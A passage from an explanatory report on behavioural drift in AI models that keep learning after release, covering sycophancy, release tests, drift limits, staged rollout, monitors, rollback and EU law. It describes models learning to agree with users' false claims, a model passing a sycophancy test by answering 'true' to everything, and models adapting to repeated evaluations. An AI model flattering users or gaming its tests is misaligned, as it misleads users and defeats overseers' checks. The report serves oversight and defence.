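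Another proposal is to separate the stable parts of a model, which contain its safety behaviour, from the parts that learn in use. Low-rank adaptation partly does this by training small added layers, which Transformer compares to a sticky note on a cookbook. A developer can remove these layers, but while in place they can change any of the model's behaviour, including its safety behaviour. Mytsyk and colleagues reduced sycophancy by training only such layers, and a biased reward could presumably increase it just as much.

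Regular alignment training can correct drift that the limits don't prevent, but it has to undo as much drift as builds up between sessions. If users' reactions raise the log-odds of agreement by 0.1 per round, training after every tenth round has to lower them by 1, and agreement that started at 10% would reach 23% before each correction. Chan's objection about cost applies to repeating the full process, but not necessarily to a short course of training on a small dataset like the one Kutasov and colleagues used.

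Chan hopes for models whose core beliefs and values resist change. The philosopher W. V. Quine described human beliefs as a web, in which experience easily changes the outer beliefs, while logic and basic values near the centre change last. Networks may have a similar structure, since some research suggests that fine-tuning adds only a shallow layer around what a network already does. Chan leaves open whether developers could ensure that the right values end up at the centre.

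### Tests that can block a release

Developers can test a new checkpoint before it replaces the old one and reject it if it fails. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, recommends building these tests from past incidents and failures under stress, so that an update can't bring back an old fault unnoticed. The survey acknowledges that this slows improvement, and suggests strict checks for agents with powerful tools and looser ones for assistants with read-only access. This division suits tool accidents better than sycophancy, because sycophancy does much of its harm in ordinary conversation.

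Some tests for sycophancy don't need an answer key. Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether an answer stays the same when something irrelevant changes. The user's opinion is irrelevant to a factual question, so the developer can ask each question with and without it and count how often the answer changes. Mytsyk and colleagues measured sycophancy this way. Their collapsed model showed a weakness in the method, because a model that answers "true" to everything never changes its answer and gets a perfect score. Developers therefore also need some questions with known answers.

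Tests that use single questions also miss behaviour that develops over time. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends testing whole interaction histories that include repetition, disagreement and pauses between sessions, under different memory settings. Testers can then check whether a model states a doubtful interpretation with growing confidence, or uses a weakness that someone mentioned in another context. Simulated users are enough to find such patterns, but only studies with people can show whether anyone becomes dependent.

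#### A checkpoint that agrees 2 points more often

Suppose a new checkpoint does better than the current one on mathematics and coding tests, and users prefer it in an A/B test. It also agrees with 12% of users' false claims, while the current one agrees with 10%. The mathematics and coding tests can't detect this change because no user in them makes a false claim. The change may raise the checkpoint's score in the A/B test, because people like the agreeing answers. If one message in twenty contains a false claim, the change affects one answer in a thousand, or 1,000 answers a day in a product that gives a million.

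A sycophancy test with 100 questions would probably miss it. If each version gets its own random sample of *n* questions, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / *n* + 0.12 × 0.88 / *n*)

With 100 questions for each version, the standard error of the difference in scores is 4.4 percentage points, more than twice the true drop. The new checkpoint would score at least as well as the old one more than a third of the time. If the developer blocks a release only when the measured drop exceeds two standard errors, they would block this checkpoint about 6% of the time. To block it 80% of the time, they would need about 3,800 questions for each version.

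Testing both versions on the same questions helps, because neither can then get harder questions by chance. If the new checkpoint switches from correcting the user to agreeing on 3% of the questions, and switches the other way on 1%, about 780 questions are enough. An automated test of that size fits easily into a five-hour release cycle. But that cycle produces about 34 releases a week, so a threshold of two standard errors would block about three harmless checkpoints a month. Staff who get used to false alarms may start to override the test.

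#### Limits per release and limits on total drift

If the rule were that no release may be more than 3 points worse than the one before, this checkpoint and the next would both pass, even with perfect measurement. The table shows what happens if every release adds 2 points. The last column gives the number of questions per version needed to detect the total rise 80% of the time.

| Release | False claims the model agrees with | Rise since the previous release | Total rise | Questions needed |
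|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | – | – | – |
| 1 | 12% | 2 points | 2 points | 3,800 |
| 2 | 14% | 2 points | 4 points | 1,000 |
| 5 | 20% | 2 points | 10 points | 200 |
| 10 | 30% | 2 points | 20 points | 60 |

With a release every five hours, the tenth would come after about two days. Applying the 3-point limit to the total rise since the original model would block the second release. Total drift is also much easier to measure than the change in one release, so a test far too small to judge a single release will eventually reveal a steady trend. Developers need to keep the original model, or at least its answers, for comparison.

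Once a model reaches a limit on total drift, every further update with the same bias fails until someone finds the cause, even if the update's other changes are useful. An easy workaround is to make the current checkpoint the new baseline, but this turns the limit back into a limit on drift per release.

Frequent testing can also make the tests less reliable. Chan warns that models may adapt to evaluations that developers run repeatedly, especially if the results become part of the training signal. Even if the models don't adapt, a developer who keeps adjusting the training until a checkpoint passes will sometimes get one that passed by luck. Fresh questions that the training team never works with reduce this problem, but they don't help with changes nobody expected. For example, *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model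 that began to bring up goblins more often after developers rewarded it for a "Nerdy" personality, a change that few release tests would have covered.

#### Held-out users and staged rollout

A developer can exclude a random group of users from the updates and leave them on the originally tested model for some months. If the other users give ever higher ratings but do no better on later outcomes, the updates have probably taught the model to please. The developer also keeps some users whose tastes the newer checkpoints haven't influenced, though these users get an outdated product. Comparing ratings alone isn't enough, since people in both groups may enjoy agreement. Harm to a small minority is also easy to miss. If 2% of users are susceptible, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, a held-out group of 10,000 contains only about 200 of them.

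Staged rollout limits how many people a bad checkpoint reaches. In a shadow test, the new checkpoint answers real requests, but users see only the old one's answers. In a canary release, a small share of users gets the new version, and software restores the old one if certain measurements worsen. This works well for detecting crashes but much less well for subtle changes. If 1% of a million daily conversations go to the new checkpoint for five hours, it handles about 2,100 of them. If one in twenty of those contains a false claim, about 100 are relevant, no more than in the small test set. If the only measurements are satisfaction scores, a more flattering checkpoint will pass every stage.

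#### Testing where the updates lead

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing the learning process as well as its results. Before release, testers would put a model through long series of simulated interactions, let it learn from them, and pause the learning at intervals to measure how its behaviour had changed. They would then use the records to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed model's behaviour will change. The proposal is meant mainly for systems that learn separately for each user, where nobody can test every version. It would also suit a shared model whose developer wants to know what thirty updates on a certain reward would do.

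The paper describes two ways this could fail. Small differences between the simulation and real use might grow until the predictions are worthless, as in long-range weather forecasts. Or a model might have several stable end states, and the simulations might reach only the harmless ones. Rare paths are hard to find in any case. If one path in a hundred ends badly, 50 simulations will miss it about 60% of the time. The paper reports no experiments, so it is not known how serious these obstacles are for language models.

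### Logs, monitoring and rollback

When a bad update gets through, the developer has to notice it, find the cause and undo it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes mandatory logs of what a model learned in deployment. A useful log would link each checkpoint to the feedback, reward formula and test results behind it. Cursor could correct Composer's reward only because its staff could trace the missing edits to a flaw in the reward. However, logs record what went into an update, while its effects may appear in answers to different prompts. Logs also contain private conversations that users may want the company to delete.

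Monitoring can continue between releases. Chan points to classifiers that check a model's answers as it gives them, and to probes, small programs that read the model's internal activity and perform about as well as language-model classifiers with a fraction of the computation. The Oxford group hopes to check after every batch of updates whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal are still intact, which might reveal damage before behaviour changes, but it concedes that the tools for this don't exist yet. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a monitor calibrated on the released checkpoint may raise false alarms about an updated model or miss new kinds of failure.

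Rollback is the most dependable remedy if the developer has kept the earlier checkpoints. If agreement has risen steadily over 30 checkpoints, the developer can find the last acceptable one in at most five tests by testing the middle one, ruling out half, and repeating with the rest. A company may still hesitate to give up later improvements, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest circuit-breakers that automatically pause or reverse learning when a monitor detects trouble. These act faster than a committee but can't respond to problems the monitor misses.

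### Learning stored as text

Stored memory is also a safeguard, because people can read what the system has learned before it takes effect and delete it afterwards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares removing a harmful pattern from the weights to brain surgery. Harmful lessons are also harder to spot there. For example, a system might conclude from thousands of ratings that people like to hear that they were right in an argument. Any competent reviewer would be alarmed to see this as a written rule, but would struggle to spot it in the weights, where it is a slight change to billions of numbers.

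Text can't fully replace weight updates. A written rule works for an instruction such as leaving out test orders, but it is a poor way to teach good judgment about code. Reviewers also can't read millions of notes carefully, and notes that look harmless can still do harm. In the study by Jain, Park and colleagues, ordinary memory profiles made some models much more agreeable. Stored notes can also reinforce themselves, because the system writes new notes from answers that the old ones influenced.

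Written rules are most useful for lessons that are easy to state and risky to get wrong, such as when to refuse or how to treat a user's factual claims. A developer could accept changes of this kind only as written rules that a person approves, and use weight updates for matters like code style. Training on code style can still affect refusals, but this division would remove the direct reward for dropping them.

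### The law in December 2026

Paragraph 4 of *Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any remaining feedback loops with suitable measures. For example, if a hiring tool that learns from recruiters ranks certain applicants low, recruiters never interview them, and the next update gets no evidence that they would have done well. The paragraph arguably also covers a tool that learns to confirm recruiters' hunches because they reward it for doing so, although the article doesn't mention approval or flattery.

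The rule doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for changing the Act. According to the National Law Review, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. A general chatbot that gives relationship advice would normally fall outside both groups.

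Article 15 sets no numerical limit on drift, even for the systems it covers. It requires consistent accuracy throughout a system's life and a statement of that accuracy in the instructions for use, but it doesn't specify how often a developer must measure accuracy again. Recital 155, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, partly addresses this by describing monitoring after release as a way to deal with risks from systems that keep learning. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal difficulties and shortcomings in the article's robustness provisions more generally.

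Other rules treat a model as a finished product. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out that parts of the AI Act and California's SB 53 apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. This threshold is a proxy for capability and becomes less reliable if a model gains abilities in use. Audits go out of date for the same reason. Some lawyers would rather regulate companies than models, but Wilf-Townsend doubts that this fully solves the problem, since important changes could happen after a model has left the company's control.

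Wilf-Townsend illustrates the question of liability with an insurance agent whose daily use gradually teaches a model to discriminate. The original developer had prevented discrimination, a software firm had adapted the model for insurers, and the agent intended no harm and had little way of noticing the change, so it is unclear which of them should pay. The example depends on the agent having a private copy of the model that changes with use. When a company collects reactions from all its users and updates one shared model, as Cursor did, the company designs the reward, runs the tests and decides what to release. This makes responsibility much easier to assign, and a regulator can demand logs and limits on drift from a single company. With private copies, regulators might have to monitor what each person's model had learned, which he warns could raise serious privacy concerns.
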